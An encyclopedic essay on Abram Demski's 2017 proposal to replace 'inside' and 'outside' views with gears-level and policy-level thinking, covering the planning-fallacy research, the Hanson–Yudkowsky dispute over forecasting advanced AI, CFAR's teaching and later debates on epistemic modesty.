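# Abram Demski's distinction between gears-level and policy-level thinking

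## Inside and outside views, and the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky, 1976 to 2013

In November 2017 the AI-safety researcher Abram Demski proposed that people stop contrasting an "inside view" with an "outside view" and instead practise two skills, which he did not regard as opposites. Gears-level thinking means building explicit causal models of the world, and policy-level thinking means modelling and correcting one's own way of reaching conclusions.

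Demski wanted to replace the contrast between inside and outside views, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced to explain why people misjudge how long their own projects will take. The contrast was later used in an argument, mainly between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, over whether history can be used to predict when advanced AI will arrive and what it will do.

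### Forecasting one's own projects

In 1976 Kahneman was leading a team writing a high-school course on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. He recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that after about a year of Friday meetings the team had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and some sample lessons. He asked everyone to write down, privately, how long the finished draft would take, and the answers ran from one and a half to two and a half years. Then he asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated the present team slightly below average. Fox had known this when he wrote down his own optimistic estimate a few minutes earlier, but had not connected the two. The team carried on and finished eight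 years later, but nobody ever used the textbook.

Taking the inside view means forecasting from the details of the case at hand, such as the chapters written so far, the chapters still to write, and a few months' margin. Taking the outside view means forecasting from how similar past cases turned out. The past cases the forecaster treats as similar are the reference class (here, the teams Fox remembered), and a base rate is how often an outcome occurred within that class (here, 40 percent for giving up).

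Kahneman, more careful with this story than many who retell it, calls the accuracy of Fox's figures in this one case "surely a fluke" and refuses to count it as evidence. He also treats the base rate as a starting point. A sensible person guessing the height of a woman in New York begins with the city's average, then guesses higher on learning that her son is the starting center of his school's basketball team. Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) made the general claim that decision makers tend to consider their problems unique, neglect the statistics of the past, and so forecast too optimistically.

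The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross telephoned 37 students who were finishing honours theses. On average, the students expected to need another 33.9 days, and those who finished took 55.5. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted.

A later experiment in the same paper tested a way to correct the bias. The researchers gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour, due in one or two weeks, and the computer logged when each student finished. A control group predicted a finishing time. A second group first recalled how its past assignments had gone. A third group did the same and also wrote a plausible scenario in which they would finish this assignment at their usual time. The control group predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. Recall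 alone barely helped, and that group predicted 5.3 days and took 6.3. Adding the scenario removed the bias, with students predicting 7.0 days and taking 7.0.

But their average miss was still 1.9 days, about the same as everyone else's, though their errors were now split evenly between too early and too late. Forecasts based only on the students' usual habit, a pure outside view, would have missed by more than their own guesses did. The students reported that they typically finished 1.3 days before a deadline, but they finished nearly three days before the one-week deadline and nearly five before the two-week one. The experiment therefore suggests that connecting a forecast to past cases can correct a lean towards optimism, but it doesn't support ignoring the details of the current case.

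Planners have since come to use the method routinely. They call it reference class forecasting, which means predicting a case from the statistics of similar past cases. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, reports that the American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 papers on the method. Most of the comparisons it describes favour the method over conventional estimates, though a study of Icelandic transport projects found no clear reason to switch, perhaps because the existing estimates were already good. The review also reports that scholars disagree about why projects overrun, with some blaming complexity and ordinary error more than optimism. For personal projects, Friesdorf (2020), in *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, found less optimistic bias with the method in three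 of four studies.

### The mailing-list exchange of 2005

All of that evidence concerns things people do repeatedly. Hanson, who teaches at George Mason University, wanted to know how far the lesson applied beyond them. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a message to the futurist mailing list extropy-chat, Hanson (2005) asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the process that will produce an innovation instead of looking at how long similar innovations took.

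Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, replied that no past situation was similar enough to AI. He argued that an outside view needs data that are nearly independent and identically distributed, like repeated draws from one unchanging source. Analogies don't meet this standard, and people tend to pick them after deciding what the answer ought to be. He concluded that there is no outside view of when AI will arrive, and that anyone who puts a date on it is in trouble.

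Hanson offered a reference class anyway, made up of all the occasions on which someone predicted an event supposedly unlike anything before it. He proposed counting how often the event happened and how long it took. Yudkowsky (2005), in the same *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* thread, thought this illegitimate because Hanson had chosen the class with a good idea of what it would contain. Hanson could instead have chosen predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. No existing source lists the members of Hanson's class, so whoever compiles it must decide what counts, and will tend to remember the cases that suit the thesis. Fox's reference class had worked because it was obvious. Yudkowsky declined to say what makes a class obvious, because he thought any list of criteria would give people more places to cheat.

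Hanson (2005) answered in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* that Kahneman and Lovallo had set no such strict condition, and had warned that people treat important problems as unique even when useful statistics are available. He added that one can run a statistical analysis on any dataset. He wrote that the "inside view is so often bad" that even a crude outside view usually improves on it, much as simple linear models often beat expert intuition.

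Yudkowsky was right about the danger of choosing the reference class after seeing the question, and Hanson's example illustrates it well. But Yudkowsky's standard was too strict. Kahneman's team learned something it badly needed to know from one man's memory of a handful of curriculum teams, which is nowhere near independent and identically distributed data. Hanson's appeal to linear models also has a gap, because researchers learned that those models beat experts by scoring both on many known outcomes, and nobody had known outcomes for the arrival of AI.

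### Hanson's forecast from past growth

In June 2008 Hanson produced an outside view of the kind Yudkowsky had ruled out. In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson (2008) used "singularity" to mean a rare, abrupt shift to a much faster rate of growth. He counted perhaps four so far: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. His article for IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, gives doubling times for population in the hunting and farming eras and for economic output since.

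| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60-fold |
| Next era, if the pattern holds | about 3 weeks to 3 months | 60- to 250-fold |

The last row divides fifteen years, or about 780 weeks, by 250 and by 60, which gives a world economy that doubles every three to thirteen weeks. Hanson wrote "a week to a month" in both places, but that range would need a jump of roughly 180- to 780-fold, not his 60 to 250. The error hardly matters to the general picture, since an economy that doubles every three months would still be very strange, but it is a reason to put little weight on the precise figure.

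Hanson estimated when the next transition would come by counting the doublings in earlier eras of growth. The hunting economy doubled nine times before farming took over, and the farming economy doubled seven times before industry took over. The industrial economy had already doubled ten times, so the next transition might be overdue. If the era of brain growth, which lasted sixteen doublings, is the better guide, the transition should come by around 2075. Hanson guessed that machine intelligence would drive it, most likely through computer emulations of scanned human brains.

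Hanson's most important conclusion for the dispute was about who would gain: he expected moderate inequality and "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world". Some people worried that a small project might build an AI that became powerful enough within weeks to take over the world. Hanson thought this unlikely because the advantage of going first seemed to have shrunk with each transition. Britain began the industrial revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe. He offered three possible reasons for the shrinking advantage: fewer generations now pass per doubling time, insights spread more easily without their holders displacing everyone else, and interdependent competitors find it harder to push each other aside.

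Hanson's argument here rests on a trend in first-mover advantage, drawn from very few cases, and on three causal explanations of why the trend should continue. The growth rates add almost nothing to it. A critic who thinks that an AI could keep its insights to itself, or could do without trading partners, has to dispute those explanations with Hanson, and the reference class can't settle the matter for either of them. Hanson nevertheless closed by warning readers to expect "excuses" for why the next singularity would be an exception, since inside views let people show off what they know.

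### Yudkowsky's ranking and Hanson's abstractions

That warning annoyed Yudkowsky so much that he wrote a parable, *The Outside View's Domain* (2008). He did not object to the outside view in general. His earlier post *Planning Fallacy* had recommended it for any project broadly similar to previous ones, and had told readers to accept the hideously long estimate it gives. In the parable, Plato argues that life and death belong with sleeping and waking in the class of cyclical processes, and that souls therefore survive in Hades. Whenever Phaecrinon points out a difference, Plato accuses him of taking the inside view. Phaecrinon asks why life is not like a candle, which burns down and does not light again. He says that two people with different "self-evident" reference classes have no way to continue their argument, but that if they argue about internal causes, they can at least respond to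 each other's claims.

Yudkowsky gave the last word to Plato, who made a good point. Being able to argue more easily about causes does not make two people's conclusions more reliable, because they may only be coming to agree on something foolish.

Hanson's *Parsing The Parable* (2008) followed at once. Hanson wrote that he had never said his outside view was the only one or that it trumped every inside view, and that the two kinds are typically of comparable value. He granted that uncertainty makes it harder to choose a reference class, but said it also makes it harder to choose which causes to model and what values to give them. He asked for a clear, reviewable inside analysis of how unequal the transition would be, and said he had so far only seen people note that nobody could rule out huge inequality.

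Hanson also suspected Yudkowsky of believing that he understood future AI the way aerospace engineers understand aircraft. In the comments Yudkowsky denied it and set out a ranking:

1. A precise inside view, such as an engineer's calculation from well-understood parts, is very strong, though it takes effort.
2. An outside view with many samples is strong and easy.
3. An imprecise inside view is weak and confusing, and always open to unknown unknowns.

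By Yudkowsky's own account, then, his reasoning about AI ranked lowest. It could beat Hanson's forecast only if that forecast was not a proper outside view. Yudkowsky claimed it was not, because statistics from one process do not carry over to processes with different internal causes. He listed four differences, including thought at the speed of transistors and minds that can rewrite their own source code, any one of which would invalidate the comparison with past economies.

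Hanson saw no sharp point at which comparisons stop being useful. Comparing two things requires an abstraction that covers both, and many useful abstractions, especially in social science, do not describe causes in detail. He thought Yudkowsky undervalued such abstractions because he was inexperienced in social science. Hanson also argued that people had been accumulating better ways to improve themselves for a very long time, so the trends he was extrapolating already included self-improvement. His general point about abstractions seems right, since an economist can use a growth rate without a theory of every invention behind it. But it does not show that growth rates remain a good abstraction once the things doing the inventing have changed, and Hanson had only two or three earlier transitions to support that claim.

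### The weak inside view

Yudkowsky returned to the problem in November 2008, when he and Hanson were well into a longer debate over whether a single AI could improve itself fast enough to outpace the rest of the world. Hanson had suggested checking Yudkowsky's theory against historical growth curves. It had never occurred to Yudkowsky that his view should yield numbers. He wrote that he could use it to predict that things should speed up, but not that a doubling time should fall by half.

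He called this kind of reasoning the weak inside view, and said he would trust it over an extrapolated trend only if it reached a deeper level of causes than the trend did and the balance of support was lopsided. His example was Moore's law, the doubling of computing power every eighteen months to two years. Human engineers produce that trend, and they have all thought at about the same speed. If better-designed minds running a million times faster replaced them, he argued, progress in computing should accelerate beyond the old trend. One commenter objected that chip designers already needed ever more computing power just to keep the pace constant, because each generation of chips is harder to design than the last.

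Yudkowsky wondered what the track record was when weak inside views clashed with extrapolated trends, but could not think of a historical case, which is a major weakness in the method. Hanson was less attached to his curve than the parable implied. When asked, he put the chance that the series of growth modes would fail to continue at between a quarter and a half.

The Moore's law example is persuasive, but it is mainly about speed, and Hanson already expected the whole economy to double in weeks. He and Yudkowsky disagreed most sharply about whether one project would capture the gains. The example doesn't settle that, because faster engineers could be spread across a thousand competing firms.

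### Reference class tennis

By 2010 other people were using the outside view as a debating move. A blogger on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky had founded, put the singularity in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world", gave that class a success rate of zero, and so dismissed the idea. Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, discussed this argument alongside Hanson's forecast and named the problem reference class tennis: a dispute in which each side picks the reference class that favours its conclusion. He said he could do the same by classing self-improving AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and concluding that anyone who expects business as usual will look absurdly cautious. Whatever happened, somebody could claim afterwards that it had resembled their class all along.

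His main complaint was that people used the outside view to end discussion. To test this use, he described the evidence without the labels "inside view" and "outside view". Suppose a student planned to finish each of three assignments nine or ten days early, but finished them only a day or two early. The student now promises to finish the next one eight days early. Anyone who knows this, and knows that hundreds of similar students behaved the same way, can reasonably predict one day early and refuse to hear why this time is different, because the new case comes from the same process as the many earlier ones.

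Yudkowsky then wrote out Hanson's evidence in the same way, as four lines giving the doubling times of animal brains, hunters, farmers and industry. A person might draw a forecast from those lines, but nothing in them shows that further arguments about AI would make the forecast worse. That belief comes from the evidence about students and their homework, and in Yudkowsky's view it does not carry over to AI.

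Hanson objected in the comments that this unfairly presented him as someone who wanted to end the gathering of arguments. He said he had spent more time than most people engaging with Yudkowsky's arguments, and had continued long after June 2008. He regarded inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum and thought the important thing was how well grounded one's abstractions were. He had criticized Yudkowsky's as poorly grounded. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson did not usually try to halt discussion, but maintained that the 2008 post had done so by making further use of the inside view look like vanity.

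On the personal charge Hanson has the better of it. To predict that a certain kind of argument will be weak is not to forbid it, and his post had ended by asking for an open, if wary, mind. On the logic Yudkowsky does. The planning-fallacy experiments license a person to stop thinking when the new case resembles the old ones as closely as they resemble each other, and four growth modes spread over hundreds of millions of years are not like that. (Even the homework example flatters the outside view a little, given how the students in the 1994 experiment beat their own habits.)

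### When the causes of a trend change

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) cited a precedent from economics for his side of the argument. While the US Federal Reserve was trying to hold inflation down, economists observed a stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment, called the Phillips curve. When the Fed let inflation rise to cut unemployment, employers and workers changed their expectations and the curve shifted. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas drew the general lesson that a model should be based on causes that stay fixed when policy changes.

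Yudkowsky applied the same criticism to Moore's law. Suppose human researchers double computing speed every 18 months, then start running on the computers they design. The next doubling takes 9 months and the one after that 4.5, so speed goes to infinity as the total time, 18 + 9 + 4.5 + …, approaches 36 months. He took this as a hint that the new curve should lie well above the old one, not as a forecast he believed. He thought a model without that result would make it hard to explain how human engineers had managed so much.

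He quoted Hanson's most serious reply to this, from December 2008. Hanson argued that new theories and abstractions are far too easy to invent, so people should test them on familiar matters before relying on them for remote ones: "Far is just the wrong place to try new things." Nobody has measured the "difficulty" of chip design or the stock of "knowledge" that Yudkowsky's model needs. Yudkowsky fully conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. He also complained that anyone who specifies the next doubling time is claiming to know too much, and the differing estimates support him. Hanson's 2008 post gave a week to a month, Yudkowsky's 2010 summary of the same forecast gave one to two weeks, and the 2013 paper cited Hanson's older work for a month to a year.

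The Lucas argument shows that even a long and regular trend can break once its causes change. It can help predict the direction of the break, but gives little indication of its size. Yudkowsky claimed that causal models have a further advantage, because people who disagree about causes can inspect them and check them against evidence, while people with rival reference classes can only insist on their own. His exchanges with Hanson give this claim little support. Hanson's model of the future economy relied on cheap copies of human minds, while Yudkowsky thought that faster and better-designed minds would matter far more. They had been comparing causes for five years when Hanson, shown a draft, replied that leaving a factor out of a formal model does not mean thinking it negligible. Yudkowsky agreed, but answered that the omission still biased the forecast downwards.

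## What Demski proposed in November 2017

Demski posted *Gears Level & Policy Level* on 24 November 2017, just after readers of LessWrong had seen a series of essays against modest epistemology, the view that one should move one's beliefs strongly towards those of others. Demski thought this view largely overlapped with what people called the outside view. He accepted much of the criticism of the outside view, but wrote that he was not ready to stop championing it, though he was ready to rename it. The only clear definition he could find for the old term was reference class forecasting, and he meant something else.

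### What he disliked about the old terms

Demski wanted forecasters to start at the base rate and then add what they know about the case, as Bayes' rule combines a prior probability with new evidence. Suppose, in an invented variant of Kahneman's story, that 40 percent of curriculum teams give up, so the odds of giving up are 2 to 3. Suppose also that a detailed outline after one year is twice as common among teams that finish as among teams that don't. For a team with such an outline, the odds of giving up fall to 2 to 6, or a 25 percent chance. Kahneman already treated the base rate as a starting point, so Demski's complaint applies to other people, who tend to hear "reference class forecasting" as advice to stop there.

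He also objected that the method invites reference class tennis. A person can do this alone by choosing whichever past cases make a plan look good, which Demski considered a potentially big source of bias.

Third, he objected that people who correct for the planning fallacy do more than look up how long similar projects took. They compare how close to the deadline they usually finish with how close they usually expect to finish. This comparison is only useful to someone who has already made a forecast from the details and wants to correct it. The 1994 homework experiment supports him, since the students' own guesses, though optimistic, were more accurate than forecasts based on habit alone.

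Finally, Demski argued that a person who walks past a hundred-dollar bill in Times Square, or who prepares for a flood bigger than any in living memory, is using more information than others do. Such people can seem to be disregarding the evidence, and the term "outside view" adds to this impression because it sounds like ignoring details. But they react less to each new observation because they use base rates, which weigh it against many earlier ones. This is a good defence of base rates, but not of everything people do in the name of the outside view. Yudkowsky's homework forecaster, who refuses to hear why this time is different, does ignore information, and is right to if such explanations have been wrong often enough.

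"Inside view" had a different problem, because people used it both for the naive habit they have before they learn better and for the technique of building a detailed understanding of a case. That technique takes considerable skill, and Demski thought the term belittled it. He noted that one could just as easily malign the outside view as what people rely on until they understand the case itself.

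### The gears level

The term "gears level" came from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which develops and teaches reasoning techniques. Valentine, who taught there, explained it in *Gears in understanding*, posted on LessWrong on 12 May 2017. The idea grew out of the dispute over outside views. Valentine later recalled trying to put into words why Yudkowsky had been confident that his Harry Potter novel had a good chance of making an impact, despite outside-view reasoning to the contrary.

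Valentine asks the reader to picture an opaque box with a gear sticking out at each end. Someone turns the left gear counterclockwise. As far as the reader knows, the right gear could turn either way, so when Joe peeks inside and reports that it will turn clockwise, his report is decent evidence, and more reports like it would be stronger evidence. Then the box opens, and the reader sees a row of meshed gears. Neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions, and this row has an odd number of them, so the right gear must turn counterclockwise. Either Joe or the reader's model of the gears is wrong, no matter how many people agree with Joe.

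Valentine gives three tests for how far a model has this property:

1. Does the model make predictions that could fail, and if one failed, how much else could one infer, and how precisely?
2. How incoherent is it to imagine that the model is accurate but one of its variables has a different value?
3. Could someone who trusted the model but forgot one variable work it out again from the others?

A student who adds 25 and 18, and carries the 1 because the teacher said to, does badly on all of these tests. If the answer doesn't match a count of 43 tokens, the student can conclude only that the method doesn't work for tokens. Someone who knows that the 1 stands for a ten will conclude that they made a mistake in the sum or the count. The student can also easily imagine a world where nobody carries the 1 and the method still works. A student who forgets the rule can't work it out again, but someone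 who understands it could, because they would have a spare ten to put somewhere.

Models can have gears to different degrees, and how many they have is separate from how accurate they are. Valentine wrote that "Gears-ness is not the same as goodness", and disliked the pressure in rationalist circles not to talk about models that lack gears, since most useful models lack some. A model can also have many gears and be wrong. Yudkowsky's Moore's law calculation, which arrives at infinite computing speed, does well on the three tests, but he did not believe the result.

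Valentine called the logic of the open box "immune to social pressure", but held that a person may disregard others only with evidence that their own model is accurate. This condition matters a lot because people misread gears. When CFAR retold the example in a handbook, a reader pointed out that the claim the handbook presented as plainly wrong was correct. If ten people look into the box and report the same direction, an eleventh who sees the opposite should look again.

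Demski listed four features of gears-level reasoning:

- It spreads its probability over few outcomes, so that the prediction is precise.
- It explains as well as predicts, and the evidence pins the explanation down "on all sides". (Demski credits this idea of a good explanation to the physicist David Deutsch, and contrasts it with a large neural network that classifies images extremely well but is hard to analyse.)
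- It works from first principles instead of analogy.
- It uses a model so well defined that anyone who understands it could calculate the same prediction independently.

Valentine's tests concern only how tightly the parts of a model constrain one another, while Demski also wants the evidence to constrain the model. A model can have some of Demski's features and lack others. Hanson's forecast has the fourth, because anyone can recompute it from past doubling times and so catch the slip in his arithmetic. But it lacks the third, because it extends a pattern and does not derive the next era from first principles.

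### The policy level

Demski coined the term "policy level". He said it was not a CFAR concept, though it resembled one that CFAR called the strategic level. However, the CFAR handbook that CFAR!Duncan (2022) posted, which covers roughly the organisation's first five years of work, lists a class titled "Policy-Level Decisionmaking". Demski did not give a one-line definition of the term, but listed ideas that suggest its meaning.

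Demski wrote that choosing an action is a lot like setting one's future policy, because actions influence later ones. People like to be consistent, so someone who skips today's run is more likely to skip tomorrow's.

Demski took the word "policy" from game theory, where it means a function from observations to actions. Ideally, a person's policy is in equilibrium with everyone else's, so nobody could do better by changing only their own. Someone who chooses a policy decides in advance what to do in each situation that might come up, which makes it easier to coordinate with other people and with their own past and future selves.

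Timeless and updateless decision theories go further by having an agent choose as if it were setting the rule that every relevantly similar decision process follows. Demski compared this to choosing from behind the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, where people pick the rules of a society before they know their own place in it. He argued that this gives the agent more options, though it can look like a refusal to use what one knows. Suppose that messages come from three kinds of sender, and a person can answer each kind at once or wait. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies. One of them matches the person's usual reactions, so the best of the eight can't do worse than those on average. Always waiting may be best, perhaps because quick replies to angry messages encourage more of them, even if a quick reply would suit the message that has just arrived. Finding the best policy is harder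 than reacting as usual, since the person has to judge how often each kind of message comes and what each reply leads to.

Demski's last pointer connects the policy level to the gears level. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor had recommended what she called cognitive reductions, in which a confused person works out what mental procedure would produce that confusion. Demski similarly wanted people to build a causal model of their normal way of thinking. Someone taking an outside view might note that their plans run late, while a policy-level thinker asks what in their planning makes them late.

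Most of these ideas concern action, and Demski called this probably the worst problem with his terminology, because he considered policy-level thinking "at its core" epistemic, a matter of forming accurate beliefs. He compared beliefs to maps: gears-level thinking is the practice of mapmaking and produces a good map, while policy-level thinking is the theory of mapmaking and produces a better strategy for making the next map. With the planning fallacy, the goal is a better plan, but one first has to discover that one's time estimates are miscalibrated. Someone who discovers any other consistent miscalibration can adjust for it in the same way.

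### Three steps, with an example

Demski was dissatisfied with multiplying every estimate by a correction factor and then planning as before. A planner who does this believes each plan while making it and also believes it will fail, which he called a "paradoxical mental state". Someone who keeps both facts in mind will more naturally ask which parts of the plan are likely to go wrong. He described the process in three steps.

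1. **Notice** that something is happening, and that one is doing it oneself. Experiments on the planning fallacy skip this step because the experimenters point out the situation to the participants. Demski thought it in some respects the most important step.
2. **Model the input-output relation.** Ask why one thought or did what one just did, and what usually follows. This step is the closest to reference class forecasting, since it involves refining the class of relevant cases and estimating how often each outcome occurs in it.
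3. **Adjust the policy.** Look for a steady bias, a neglected risk, or an extra variable that separates cases one had been treating as the same. Demski advised being gentle here, and working out what the old habit was good for before dropping it.

In an invented example, a planner about to promise a report in 20 days notices the familiar feeling of confidence and looks up ten earlier plans. On average, they took 1.6 times as long as planned. The five that needed an outside review averaged 2.1 times as long, and the other five averaged 1.1.

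A flat correction turns 20 days into 32. A correction that uses the cause gives 42 days if the report needs a review and 22 if it doesn't. If those figures hold, the flat estimate is ten days too short with a review and ten days too long without one. Over many plans these errors cancel out, so the planner would look well calibrated on average but still be wrong nearly every time, much like the students in 1994 who wrote out a scenario.

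Knowing the cause also helps the planner choose the right correction. If plans run late because each review takes about 20 days, the planner should add 20 days instead of multiplying by 2.1. The two methods give similar estimates for a 20-day plan, but a 5-day plan with a review would take about 25 days, while multiplying would give an estimate of only 10 or 11.

Ten cases can't show that this model is right. The reviewed plans would also average 2.1 if four came in at 1.1 and one at 6.1. They may have been the difficult plans, which would have run late anyway. The planner may also have searched for a feature that separated good plans from bad. A single feature chosen beforehand and shared by five of the ten plans would match the five worst exactly by chance once in 252 times. If someone tries twenty unrelated features of this kind, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is about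 8 percent, and the chance of a fairly good match is much higher. The planner can learn more by checking the calendar, because if reviews cause the overruns, the lost days should fall between sending the draft out and getting it back.

### Why the two skills are not opposites

Demski conceded that a pair of opposites would have been snappier. He avoided one because he wanted to name skills that people can practise, and a dichotomy would again have served to sort thinking into types. The opposite of gears-level thinking, for him, is reasoning by analogy, loose verbal argument and rules of thumb. The opposite of policy-level thinking is habit, scripted behaviour and automatic response to a stimulus, which he said has its place. A person can therefore have both skills, either one, or neither. The same invented planner could reach an estimate in four ways:

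| | Examines own way of planning | Plans as usual |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses a causal model** | "Reviews hold me up, so 42 days" | A task-by-task schedule that adds up to 20 days |
| **Uses a rule of thumb** | "I always overrun by 60 percent, so 32 days" | "About a month, like last time" |

Demski acknowledged that simple corrections for bias often belong in the lower left. He connected them with a distinction between errors and bugs. Treating a mistake as an error means seeing it as inaccuracy that one can only allow for or reduce with effort, while treating it as a bug means looking for the faulty step that keeps producing it. For example, a child may get a whole class of sums wrong because of one misunderstanding. Demski thought that real improvement in a skill depends on finding bugs.

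### Objections from readers

One reader asked whether the proposal merely moved reference class tennis up a level, since people could now say that they are terrible at planning in general but not in cases involving X, Y and Z. Demski replied that his framing "may over-sell the solution" and that some problems of choosing a reference class would remain. He suggested asking what mechanism makes X, Y and Z different, which is a move towards gears-level thinking.

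Demski gave the example of a person who hears a critique of their idea from someone they dislike. The critique seems bad, but the person knows they would probably reject anything this critic said. A naive correction is to raise their confidence in the critique by some amount. Demski preferred to judge the critique on its merits. A person who can't do so fairly, even after imagining that they had thought of the critique themselves, can write it down, tell the critic they have done so, and think it through later. If the matter isn't worth the time, he accepted that the best option left may be a crude outside-view correction, in which the person lowers their confidence in their own idea without examining the critique.

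The reply answers only part of the objection. People can invent a mechanism to justify a favourite plan about as easily as they pick a favourable reference class, and Hanson had made much the same complaint about new theories in general. But a mechanism is at least easier to disprove if it implies something one can check, like the dates in the planner's calendar.

Another reader described a practice among software teams that counts against Demski's view that it is unsatisfactory to stop at a correction factor. In agile programming, which organises work into short cycles, programmers try only to make their estimates for single tasks consistent. The team corrects for error later, when it plans weeks or months of work, and the reader reported that the correction factor can be fairly steady over the long term. Beginners at darts learn in the same way, first getting the darts to land close together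 and then shifting their aim. The programmers hold the pair of beliefs that Demski called paradoxical, and doing so seems to work for them.

A reply in the thread added a reason to put spare time in the project as a whole rather than in each task. If eight tasks have independent errors of the same typical size, the typical error of their total is only about 2.8 times that of one task (the square root of eight), because some tasks run short while others run long. Padding each task for its worst case therefore reserves far too much time. The commenter also found that eight three-week tasks with 24 weeks of shared slack went faster than eight six-week tasks, although both schedules allow 48 weeks, because people who are ahead on a six-week task tend to turn to other work.

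These reports are based on experience, without data, and they come from a setting that suits correction factors, because a team that does similar work every few weeks can keep measuring its factor. Someone planning a first book has nothing to measure, so they have more need to ask what could go wrong.

Demski believed that a person could learn to "go meta" in a split second, but he knew of no simple place to learn how. The reader who featured the post on the site admitted to not fully understanding how the two levels interact. CFAR had already tried to teach something similar in its class on the strategic level, using the example of a student who fails an exam because it covered a topic the student had skipped. Thinking "I should have studied that" is useless, since skipping the topic had seemed sensible at the time. The tactical response is to ask what the student can do now, such as extra-credit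 work. The strategic response is to ask what way of thinking would have helped the student see the problem in advance, perhaps by noticing how much class time the teacher spent on the topic.

In August 2022 Valentine, who had devised the class, reported that people nodded along, or enjoyed having their heads "explode a bit", but that it didn't change how they thought or behaved. Valentine had come to think that such shifts grow out of experience, and that a teacher can almost never produce one by pointing it out. This is one teacher's recollection of a short class, and nobody measured the results. But it fits the homework experiment, where the researchers did the noticing for the students, a step that a person working alone has to remember to take.

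## Follow-up work on deference and on the meaning of "gears", since 2017

Demski posted a follow-up about four hours after his proposal. He had praised policy-level thinking for helping people cooperate and stay sane, and he worried that readers would take this as advice to defer to others. Critics already blamed the outside view for encouraging modest epistemology, and they could easily blame policy-level thinking, its proposed replacement, for the same thing. The argument over modesty was old but had intensified again about a month earlier.

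### Lewis and Yudkowsky on modesty

In late October 2017 Gregory Lewis, who researched biological risks, defended a strong version of modesty on the Effective Altruism Forum. He held that people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of an "epistemic peer", someone equally reliable. In his example, two peers named Adam and Beatrice have discussed all their reasons for thinking that a tree is or isn't an oak. Adam still puts the chance that it is an oak at 0.8, and Beatrice at 0.4. An outsider who knows nothing about trees would do best to say 0.6, since nothing favours either of them, and Lewis argued that Adam and Beatrice should say 0.6 as well. Adam's 0.8 already reflects everything he knows about leaf shapes, so if he moves back towards it after averaging, he counts that evidence twice.

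When one side of a disagreement knows more, Lewis thought both should end up closer to that side's view. He thought an amateur should adopt the consensus of experts, as someone with a sundial should copy an atomic clock. He accepted some uncomfortable results of this position. For example, his own reasoning made him an atheist, but he put the probability that God exists at about 0.1 because some very able people believe in God.

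Lewis admitted in a footnote that plain averaging isn't quite right, and borrowed an example from Hal Finney. Someone flips two coins and shows one to each of two people, who must estimate the chance that both landed heads. Each sees heads and says 1/2. Averaging leaves them at 1/2, but either would have said 0 after seeing tails, so once they hear each other's answers they can both be certain that both coins landed heads. Lewis hoped a better formula would usually give about the same results as averaging. That seems reasonable for people who have pooled their evidence, like Adam and Beatrice, but much less so for people who haven't.

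Yudkowsky argued against modesty in November, in a book about when to trust experts. He thought modest people were following an unwritten rule. They put themselves in a very broad class, such as people who think their own reasoning is good, and assume they are as fallible as its average member, whatever else they know about themselves. But dreamers usually think they are awake. If a third of the people who think they are awake are asleep, anyone following the rule must assign a one-in-three chance to being asleep. Yudkowsky proposed using all the evidence instead, including evidence that distinguishes one member of the class from another.

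Yudkowsky did defer to some people. He once spent a couple of months scripting exercises to teach local groups to ignore sunk costs (money or effort already spent). His colleague Anna Salamon, who later led CFAR, thought they should find volunteers and improvise a session. The script failed. He then became reluctant to disagree with Salamon once she had heard his reasons, because he had used his usual method to judge which of them was thinking more clearly and had picked the wrong person. An outsider going by reputation would have made the same mistake, since Yudkowsky had the more impressive record.

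The dream example is a counterexample to the rule Yudkowsky wrote down, but Lewis can say that an awake person and a dreamer aren't peers. He then has to say who is a peer, which brings back reference class tennis. Yudkowsky had noticed that people who defer only to scientists about God can't easily object when believers defer only to priests. Lewis conceded that choosing and weighing the right experts can take so many judgements that it begins to resemble the inside view. He also conceded that few philosophers of disagreement accept modesty as strong as his, so a modest person ought to reject it. He asked for an exemption from modesty on this one question, and called the solution inelegant.

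In the comments, Lewis reduced the dispute to two claims that Yudkowsky needs, that experts go wrong fairly often and that outsiders can tell when. Lewis thought the rationalists' record showed one big success, on AI, and little else. Yudkowsky's defenders disagreed, and nobody had properly counted the successes and failures. Evidence from forecasting tournaments partly supported both sides. Some people, known as superforecasters, beat the average year after year, which they couldn't do if everyone were equally reliable. But a careful combination of many forecasts beats almost every individual.

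### "Timeless Modesty?"

In *Timeless Modesty?*, Demski (2017) examined a different argument for modesty, made from behind a veil of ignorance. Suppose two people disagree, and neither knows which of them is the careful thinker and which the stubborn one. Would they do better to agree in advance to average their beliefs?

The usual way to measure this is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability a person gave to what turned out to be true. A perfect score is 0, and worse forecasts score further below it. Suppose a claim is true, and one person gives it 0.9 while the other gives it 0.3. They score −0.11 and −1.20, for a mean of about −0.65. If both had said 0.6, both would have scored about −0.51. Averaging would have helped if the claim had been false, too, raising the mean from −1.33 to −0.92. It always helps when people disagree, because the logarithm curves downwards, so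 the score of an average is higher than the average of the scores. (This is a case of Jensen's inequality.)

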